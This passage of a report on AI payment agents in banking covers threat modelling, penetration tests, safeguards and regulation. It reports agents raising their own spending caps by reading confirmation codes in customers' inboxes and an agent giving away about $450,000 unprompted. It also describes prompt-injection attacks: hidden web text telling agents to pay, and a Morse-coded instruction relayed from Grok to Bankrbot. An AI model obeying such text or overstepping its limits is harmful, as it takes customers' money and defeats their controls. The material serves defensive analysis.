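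Breckenridge and colleagues reported their findings to Circle, the wallet provider, in September 2026. Circle now tells customers to enter the code themselves and warns them not to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. The researchers consider this advice sensible but note that it relies on customers following it, and that an agent could still reach the inbox through a browser where the customer is logged in.

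### Attacking live banks in the manner of known criminals

Benchmarks use simulated systems, but large banks also undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which hired testers attack live systems using the methods of criminal groups likely to target that bank. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires institutions selected by the authorities to run such tests, normally at least every three years.

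A test has four main steps:

1. The bank and its supervisor agree which functions to test, such as payments.
2. Intelligence specialists work out which groups would attack this bank and how, and write scenarios based on their methods.
3. The testers carry out the scenarios, for at least twelve weeks under the EU rules, while only a few people at the bank know about the test.
4. The testers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

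This is close to the full threat-modelling procedure, with an attacker profile, attack paths and a final check. It also tests what benchmarks leave out, such as whether staff notice an unusual payment and whom they call.

Under DORA, a test covers the systems, processes and technologies that support critical or important functions, including those that outside suppliers run. A fraud classifier that screens a bank's card payments would therefore normally be in scope, as would an agent that sends payments. But the definition of scope does not single out AI systems, so a bank could complete a test without anyone trying to mislead its AI assistant.

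Relying on threat intelligence makes that outcome more likely, because testers who imitate known groups will use methods those groups have already used, and criminals have little history of attacking financial AI agents. TIBER-EU partly addresses this by allowing a forward-looking scenario, based on a threat that has not yet appeared. A planted invoice would suit such a scenario. The test could show whether the bank would notice and stop the theft, although a few scenarios cannot measure how often such an attack works.

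### What criminals have done so far

Criminals have begun to write web pages that target AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes one that posed as documentation for a programming library. Text hidden from human visitors told AI agents to buy a licence key for $3, by card or in cryptocurrency, and the page also asked human developers for the money. Zscaler linked the page to similar sites through a set of ten software repositories.

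Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could make simulated payments and had no spending limit. Of the 26 models tested in the agent, four paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so there is no evidence that an agent paid outside the test.

The low price may be deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 could stay within agents' usual spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. A $50 limit would stop one page from emptying an account, but not from taking $3 from each of 10,000 agents. To catch that, as with a corrupted update, someone has to watch payments across customers.

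A second site impersonated DeBank, which tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to treat the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models was fooled when it could compare the fake with the real site. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. An agent fooled this way could send its user to a fraudulent site, and a test that checked only for unauthorised payments would miss it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported finding hidden instructions for AI systems in live web content.

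The largest losses came from agents with cryptocurrency wallets. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent with direct access to a wallet. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that gave it extra permissions, then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message containing a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction on, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

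In another case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding, apparently without being attacked. A stranger asked it for cryptocurrency worth about $320, and it sent an amount its operator valued at about $450,000.

The table compares these cases with threats that researchers had described.

| Threat | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Text on a web page makes an agent pay | Criminals have tried it, with no confirmed payment by an agent |
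| One agent passes an attacker's instruction to another | A real loss of about $150,000 |
| An agent gives money away without being hijacked | A real loss of about $450,000 |
| A payment description turns a bank's assistant against its customer | Demonstrated by security firms |
| A merchant's text raises the limit in a mandate | Demonstrated on a testbed |
| False news makes trading agents crash a share price | Simulated |

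Threat modellers had foreseen the general form of the real attacks. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection in 2023, and OWASP's top ten for agents includes insecure communication between agents. The details are harder to foresee. To anticipate the theft from Bankrbot, a team would have had to ask whether a stranger could increase an agent's permissions by giving it a token. The team could have reached this question by considering elevation of privilege, but only if its diagram showed that incoming tokens could change permissions.

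Defenders can also give a threat model too much credit after an attack. Mao and colleagues' route from prompt to transaction covers almost any case in which text causes a payment, so nearly every theft from an agent will seem to confirm it. A bank could test its foresight more strictly by writing down dated predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, it might assign a 20% probability to a criminal using a payment description to steal a customer's password within a year.

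Threats that exist only in demonstrations may still be dangerous. Few agents could move money in 2026, and several large American banks refused to let outside agents do so, which left criminals with few targets. Ordinary phone scams may also have been more profitable. Both of these reasons for the lack of recorded attacks would disappear as agents spread. Some attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them, in which case the records are already incomplete.

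### How many threats do analysts miss?

Red-team tests cover only threats that somebody has thought of, so their value depends on how complete the list of threats is. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the best-known measurement of this completeness in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). They taught STRIDE to 57 master's students, had them analyse a software system, and compared their results with a list made by experts. The students found fewer than two valid threats an hour. About a fifth of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed nearly two-thirds of those on the experts' list.

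The participants were students, so experienced analysts might miss fewer threats. The experts' list may also be incomplete, in which case the students missed more threats than were counted.

If two teams each miss 64% of the threats independently, together they will still miss about 41% (0.64²). Teams with the same training tend to miss the same threats, which makes that share larger.

But a second team does provide a way to estimate what is missing. If one team finds *n₁* threats, another finds *n₂*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

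*N* ≈ *n₁n₂* / *m*

Suppose one team finds 20 threats and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes all threats are equally easy to find, and it underestimates the total if both teams miss the same kind of attack, for example because neither has heard of prompt injection.

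In *Two Architectural Threat Analysis Techniques Compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared two ways of using STRIDE. Some students examined each component separately, and others examined pairs of interacting components. The students who examined pairs did not find more threats. This is a little surprising given Schneider's argument that reviews of single components miss attacks on agents, but the experiment used conventional software, where fewer attacks consist entirely of permitted steps.

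Language models can produce long lists of threats quickly, but researchers have trouble grading the lists. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) trained models to analyse banking systems, using a dataset generated with Microsoft's threat modelling tool. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned to match the tool's output, but the tool could miss a threat. STRIDE-GPT at least partly described two-thirds of the AP2 threats, a larger share than the students did, but the systems and the grading were too different for a fair comparison.

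None of these experiments measures how well human teams analyse a financial agent. Such an experiment would be harder to run than the STRIDE one, which used a list of correct answers to work out what share of threats the students had missed. Experts cannot yet write a dependable list for financial agents because new techniques are still appearing, as MITRE found with OpenClaw.

The experiments also count every threat equally. An analyst who finds 35 minor threats out of 100 but misses the one that lets attackers empty accounts would outscore an analyst who finds only that one. To learn which methods protect money, researchers would have to give several teams the same agent and let each team choose safeguards. They would then pay attackers who had not seen the threat models to steal from every version. The amount stolen would reflect both the threats each team missed and those it found but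 failed to stop.

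## From threats to safeguards: what banks, payment companies and supervisors do

Once a bank knows how an attack would work, it can look for places to intervene. It can remove the capability the attack depends on, block the attacker from moving from one step to the next, limit how much a successful attacker can take, or make the act traceable so that the money is easier to recover. In Shostack's terms, removing the capability eliminates the risk, and the other three mitigate it. All four are usually possible against a single threat, but they differ in how much they burden honest customers.

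### One redirected payment, four safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank offers 1,000 small firms an agent that pays their suppliers. Once a year, each firm receives an email that looks like a bill from its timber merchant but gives an attacker's account number. The email may hide an instruction to the agent, or it may just be a good forgery. The expected annual loss is

*E* = *n* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

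where *n* is the number of emails, *p* the share that lead to a payment, *L* the amount taken each time and *r* the share of it that the bank recovers. If *n* is 1,000, *p* is 5%, *L* is €4,000 and *r* is 20%, the firms lose €160,000 a year.

The bank removes the agent's ability to add payees or change account numbers. The agent can still pay the timber merchant's known account every Friday, but a staff member has to enter new accounts on a separate screen. No email can then make the agent pay the attacker. The attacker can still try to fool the staff member, and if 1% of emails succeed, the firms lose €32,000.

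To block this attack path, the bank checks the payee's name against the receiving account. The Australian bank CommBank supplies other institutions with such a check, called NameCheck. It indicates whether account details look right, according to CommBank's *Shaping the Future of Transaction Banking*. If the check reports a mismatch to an AI agent that the attacker has already deceived, the agent may dismiss it. Ordinary software should therefore hold the payment and warn the customer directly.

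A cap on first payments to a new account limits the loss. Traceability requires a record of what the agent read, which account number it took and from where, and who approved the payment. When the first firm complains, the bank can search these records for every other agent that has read the same account number and stop their payments to it.

| Safeguard | What changes | Expected annual loss | Cost to honest customers |
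|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | €160,000 | – |
| Agent cannot add or change payees | *p* falls to 1% | €32,000 | Staff enter every new supplier |
| Name check | *p* falls to 1% | €32,000 | False warnings about firms that trade under another name |
| €500 cap on first payments | *L* falls to €500 | €20,000 | Large first bills go out late |
| Searchable record | *r* rises to 50% | €100,000 | The bank keeps more of their correspondence |

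The value of each safeguard depends on the others. Suppose the €500 cap holds up 20,000 genuine payments a year, and each one costs €5 in phone calls and delays. On its own, the cap saves €140,000 and costs €100,000. If the bank already has the name check, the cap saves only €28,000, which is less than it costs. A €2,000 cap that holds up 2,000 payments would then be better, since it saves €16,000 and costs €10,000.

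This calculation assumes that the name check keeps working. A criminal who opens an account under nearly the same name as the timber merchant could push *p* back to 5%, and a bank with no cap would again lose €160,000 a year. A bank should therefore also calculate what each safeguard is worth if the one before it fails.

### Why the decisive limits sit outside the model

Ordinary software does most of the work in these safeguards. The general argument for relying on it runs as follows:

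1. A model that reads text from outsiders can be misled by it.
2. Software that compares an amount or an account number with a stored rule does not interpret that text.
3. Every payment passes through this software, and neither the model nor anything the model can reach is able to change the rule.
4. Therefore no text can cause a larger loss than the rule allows.

When software restricts which actions an agent can take, the loss from any one action is at most the largest loss among the permitted actions. This limit doesn't depend on the model or the text it reads, so it holds even for wordings that nobody has tried.

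A fixed limit, such as a €500 cap, also still applies when the model changes. FINOS (2026), the Fintech Open Source Foundation, warns in its AI Governance Framework that providers may alter a model without telling their customers, so that it no longer behaves as it did when they tested it. A bank then has to repeat its red-team tests, but the cap does not depend on how the model behaves.

Uchibeke's replayed contest attacks support the conclusion, since no money reached a forbidden recipient once a check was placed between the agent and the payment tool. Real systems tend to fail at keeping the rule out of the model's reach. The agents that raised their own spending caps did so by reading the confirmation code in the customer's inbox. In the camera attack on AP2, the system enforced the limit correctly, but the merchant had supplied the value of that limit.

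Even a sound limit caps only the losses that come directly from the transactions it checks. The false login request at Bunq moved no money, and a trading agent can help crash a share price while keeping every order within its permissions. The argument for limits is therefore strongest for payments. For trading agents, someone also has to monitor the whole market, for example with automatic halts.

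### Attacks that stay beneath the limits

An attacker can stay under a limit and repeat the theft on many accounts, so the bank also needs a way to recognise suspicious payments that break no rule.

Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a system that combines the two. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, started with about 1.3 million computer-generated card payments. The simulation added 12,317 attacks and 1,422 agents, each with an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope. The threat model assumes outside criminals, people who take over accounts, and malicious or compromised agents.

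A classifier estimates the probability of fraud from the payment and the customer's history. Separate rules check the agent's identity, limit and scope. The system rejects payments that clearly break the rules, sends suspicious ones to a reviewer and approves the rest.

| Simulated attack | What happens | Detected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope violation | An agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% | Rejected all |
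| Malicious delegation | Someone abuses delegated spending authority | 100% | Rejected all |
| Abnormal behaviour | An agent departs sharply from its usual pattern | 99.77% | Sent 97.79% to review |
| Impersonation | An attacker poses as a trusted agent | 99.73% | Sent 83.46% to review, rejected 16.15% |
| Compromised agent | An attacker manipulates or takes over a genuine agent | 72.27% | Sent 72.52% to review, approved 27.29% |

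The perfect scores are not very informative, because the simulation's scope violations break the same rule that the system checks. The last row most resembles the redirected timber payment, where a genuine agent with valid credentials does what an attacker wants. The system approved more than a quarter of the payments in that row.

The system approved 34.91% of fraudulent payments, but these made up only 17% of the money at stake. Based on the reported totals, the average fraud it approved was worth about $270, and the average one it stopped was worth about $690. The simulated attackers follow fixed patterns, but a real attacker who noticed that smaller frauds were more likely to get through would take smaller amounts more often.

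Data on customers' spending behaviour improved the classifier far more than details about their agents did. Its average F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses fraud or raises false alarms, rose from 52% to 67% when Ogunsusi added spending behaviour, and then to 69% with the agents' details. This result may not hold for real agents. In the simulation, paying at night made a transaction more suspicious, but an agent that waits for a price to drop may well buy at three in the morning. Ogunsusi says the system still needs testing on real payments by agents.

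### Honest customers and hurried approvals

The system also stopped 1.03% of legitimate payments. Because legitimate payments are so common, that comes to about 2,660, against about 980 frauds stopped. A reviewer would see nearly three payments labelled legitimate for every fraud. The number of honest customers' payments stopped may be lower, because the totals imply that some of the simulated attacks were labelled "legitimate".

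A fixed limit is even blunter, because a rule that stops a thief's €3,000 payment also stops the customer's deposit on a new kitchen. The bank can let the customer record an exception in advance, on a screen the agent cannot use, for one account, one amount and one month. This permits only one extra payment, so the possible loss is still bounded. But the customer has to do some of the work the agent was supposed to take over, and someone with many new suppliers will ask for broader exceptions.

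Asking customers to approve payments doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the customer has to approve them all, they receive 999 harmless requests for each fraudulent one. Software that asks only about unusual payments can bring that ratio closer to the three to one in Ogunsusi's simulation. People may read rare requests more carefully, but the simulation has no human reviewers, so it provides no evidence of this.

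The person asked to approve a payment may also be relying on the agent's description of it. The request should come from ordinary software rather than the agent, and should state facts taken from the payment itself, such as that the customer has never sent money to this account before. For the largest payments, a delay that the customer cannot waive is safer than another question, because a thief on the phone can coach the customer through each answer.

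### Two catalogues for the financial sector

Banks can take some safeguards from published lists. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), an early sector-wide list, bases its choice of controls on threats and separates threats new to generative AI from familiar ones such as denial of service.

One of FS-ISAC's examples is BlackMamba, a demonstration program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code and record what people type. FS-ISAC says such an attack needs a connection to a language model, a way to send out the stolen data, and a way onto the victim's computer. It then proposes layered controls, including blocking access to language models, restricting the messaging channel and filtering email. It derives these safeguards as in the timber example, placing them along the attack path.

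The catalogue already described two techniques later used in the theft from Bankrbot. One was recursive prompt injection, in which one model's output carries an instruction to another, and the other was the use of Morse code to disguise an instruction. The catalogue also listed "excessive agency" as a risk, meaning that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should. But a team would have had to combine these three entries itself to anticipate the theft. Other parts have aged less well, since much of the document concerns systems that answer questions, and its longest early passages are about false statements in model output.

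FINOS, whose members include financial firms, keeps a more current list. The first version of its framework had 30 risks and mitigations. Version 2.0 raised the total to 46 and added six pairs for agents, each matching a risk with a mitigation, according to FINOS (2025). These pairs address threats such as memory poisoning, lasting compromise of an agent and tampering by suppliers. FINOS intends firms to build the mitigations into running systems as well as write them into policy.

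Version 3 came out on 26 October 2026. A firm starts with a particular use, such as an agent that pays suppliers, and answers questions to find out which risks apply. It then looks up the mitigations, which include references to the EU AI Act, NIST, OWASP and other standards. This saves a compliance team from repeating the same analysis for every regulator.

A security team that read only the security entries in the FINOS catalogue would miss its discussion of instructions hidden in retrieved documents. FINOS puts that discussion under "Inadequate System Alignment", an operational risk, alongside poor tone and incomplete advice. A team can use the catalogue as a reminder that planted text is a danger, but it has to work out the attack path itself, including that the text arrives in a bill from the timber merchant and that the loss occurs when someone adds a new payee.

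### What banks and payment companies did in 2026

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a joint paper on AI agents that shop. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, the paper assumes that attackers will compromise or impersonate agents and merchants and find new ways to deceive people. The banks also expect more payment disputes, which would give dishonest customers more chances to deny that a purchase was theirs.

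Some of the dangers don't involve criminals. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that the banks' paper mentions agents that ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and agents that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," the banks write. An attacker model that covers these dangers includes the agent's developer, who has more access than any outsider and whose goal may be commission rather than theft.

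The paper's five principles are transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between systems. These are too general for a reader to tell which attack each one would stop. The most specific proposal, described in PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), is an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment. Such a record would show whether a customer who asked for a $50 camera had agreed to pay $80, but it would do less to prevent the sale.

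The banks also have a commercial interest in the rules. When customers are steered away from cards, the banks lose fees, and the customers may lose some protection. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* tells European banks that the winner will probably be whoever provides the "trust layer". Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, points out that other companies are not waiting for the banks.

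In September, Visa and Mastercard released products for managing the risks of agents, and they are working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). Visa replaces card details with a token that only one authorised agent can use, and vets the companies that supply agents, according to its *Security and Trust*. A thief who copies the token cannot spend with it elsewhere, but the token does not help if the authorised agent has read a forged bill. Mastercard acknowledges that a payment may be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended.

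Verifying agents also doesn't prevent fraud by fake shops, because a correctly identified agent with a valid mandate can still pay a shop that will never send the goods. Fraudulent sites posing as established British retailers have appeared in ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. The Green Sheet, a payments magazine, notes that most major protocols mainly check whether the buyer can be trusted.

Banks are also using agents for defence. CommBank (2026) reports that its staff took three months to build one that spots new kinds of fraud and helps to write defences against them. This could shorten how long a new kind of fraud works everywhere. But an agent that studies fraud reads material that fraudsters supply, so it needs its own threat model. A person or a fixed test should also check each new rule before it blocks or permits payments.

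### Agents that banks did not let in

In October 2026, large American banks reported finding outside AI agents operating in their customers' accounts. In many cases, the customers had given the agent their username and password, against the bank's terms, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which draws on reporting by Axios.

Sharing a password with an agent defeats most of the safeguards described so far. An authorised connection can let an agent see balances without being able to pay anyone, while a password lets it do everything the customer can. The bank's records show a normal login, which makes the agent's actions harder to trace. An agent that also reads the customer's email may be able to collect the bank's confirmation codes.

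Banks that refuse to let outside agents move money eliminate the risk on connections they control, but some customers who badly want an agent will use one anyway, with more power and less supervision than it would have through an approved connection. A bank that offered a narrow payment permission, such as up to €100 a week to known payees, might face less risk than one that offered none. That depends on how many customers would switch to the approved connection, which banks are in the best position to find out.

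In November, major American banks warned customers that they could be financially responsible for their AI agents' mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). This shifts the risk to customers and reduces it only so far as it discourages them from sharing passwords. It may also make customers slower to admit that an agent was involved, which would deny banks information they need to prevent further thefts.

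The law partly supports the banks. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer is generally not "unauthorised" if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it and has not told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer allowed. The rule was written with people in mind, and it does not settle what happens when a customer gives a password to software and a stranger then directs that software through hidden text.

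### What supervisors ask for

Some binding rules already require much of what a threat model contains, although they leave the method to the bank. The American banking agencies' 2001 information-security standards require banks to identify foreseeable internal and external threats to customer information, assess their likelihood and potential damage, and judge whether existing controls are sufficient. Because the standards protect customer information, they clearly cover an assistant that leaks bank statements but apply less clearly to an agent that pays a forged bill.

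The EU's DORA goes further, requiring threat-led penetration tests for selected institutions. It also requires financial firms to continuously assess the cyber threats relevant to their functions and to review their risk scenarios at least once a year. To do this for a payment agent, a bank would almost certainly have to consider who might attack the agent and how.

Britain's binding rules on operational resilience focus on disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, requires banks to identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption each could tolerate, and test whether they would stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. This approach easily covers an AI payment agent that goes offline, but an agent that kept running and sent a few payments a day to the wrong account might never reach the limit.

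The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) makes binding rules through notices, one of which requires basic precautions such as security updates and multi-factor authentication. In November 2025, MAS consulted on proposed guidelines for AI, including AI agents. Firms would list their uses of AI, rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply controls throughout its life cycle. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when judging the firm's risk.

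The US Treasury and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, have published non-binding reports on AI. The Treasury's report of March 2024 describes four kinds of attack on AI systems: poisoning their data, extracting private data from them, evading them and copying them. It was written before banks had to worry about payment agents, so a bank that treated the list as complete would miss redirected payments. In November 2024, the FSB warned of cyberattacks, dependence on a few suppliers, weak governance of models and data, and markets in which many firms' models act alike. No bank can detect the last of these risks by modelling only the threats to itself, and the FSB addressed its recommendations mainly to authorities, who can compare many firms.

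Under guidance on model risk in force since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them independently and monitor their performance. These checks are valuable, but they also illustrate a wider difference between supervision and threat modelling. A bank can document that its fraud classifier is accurate on past payments without having considered what a criminal would try next.

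The binding rules most relevant to a redirected payment do not mention AI. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a customer authorises a euro transfer. In Britain, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised payment scams since October 2024, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers, which no safeguard on the payer's agent can do. But the British rule protects people who were deceived into making a payment, and it is unclear how it applies when the thief deceived only the agent.
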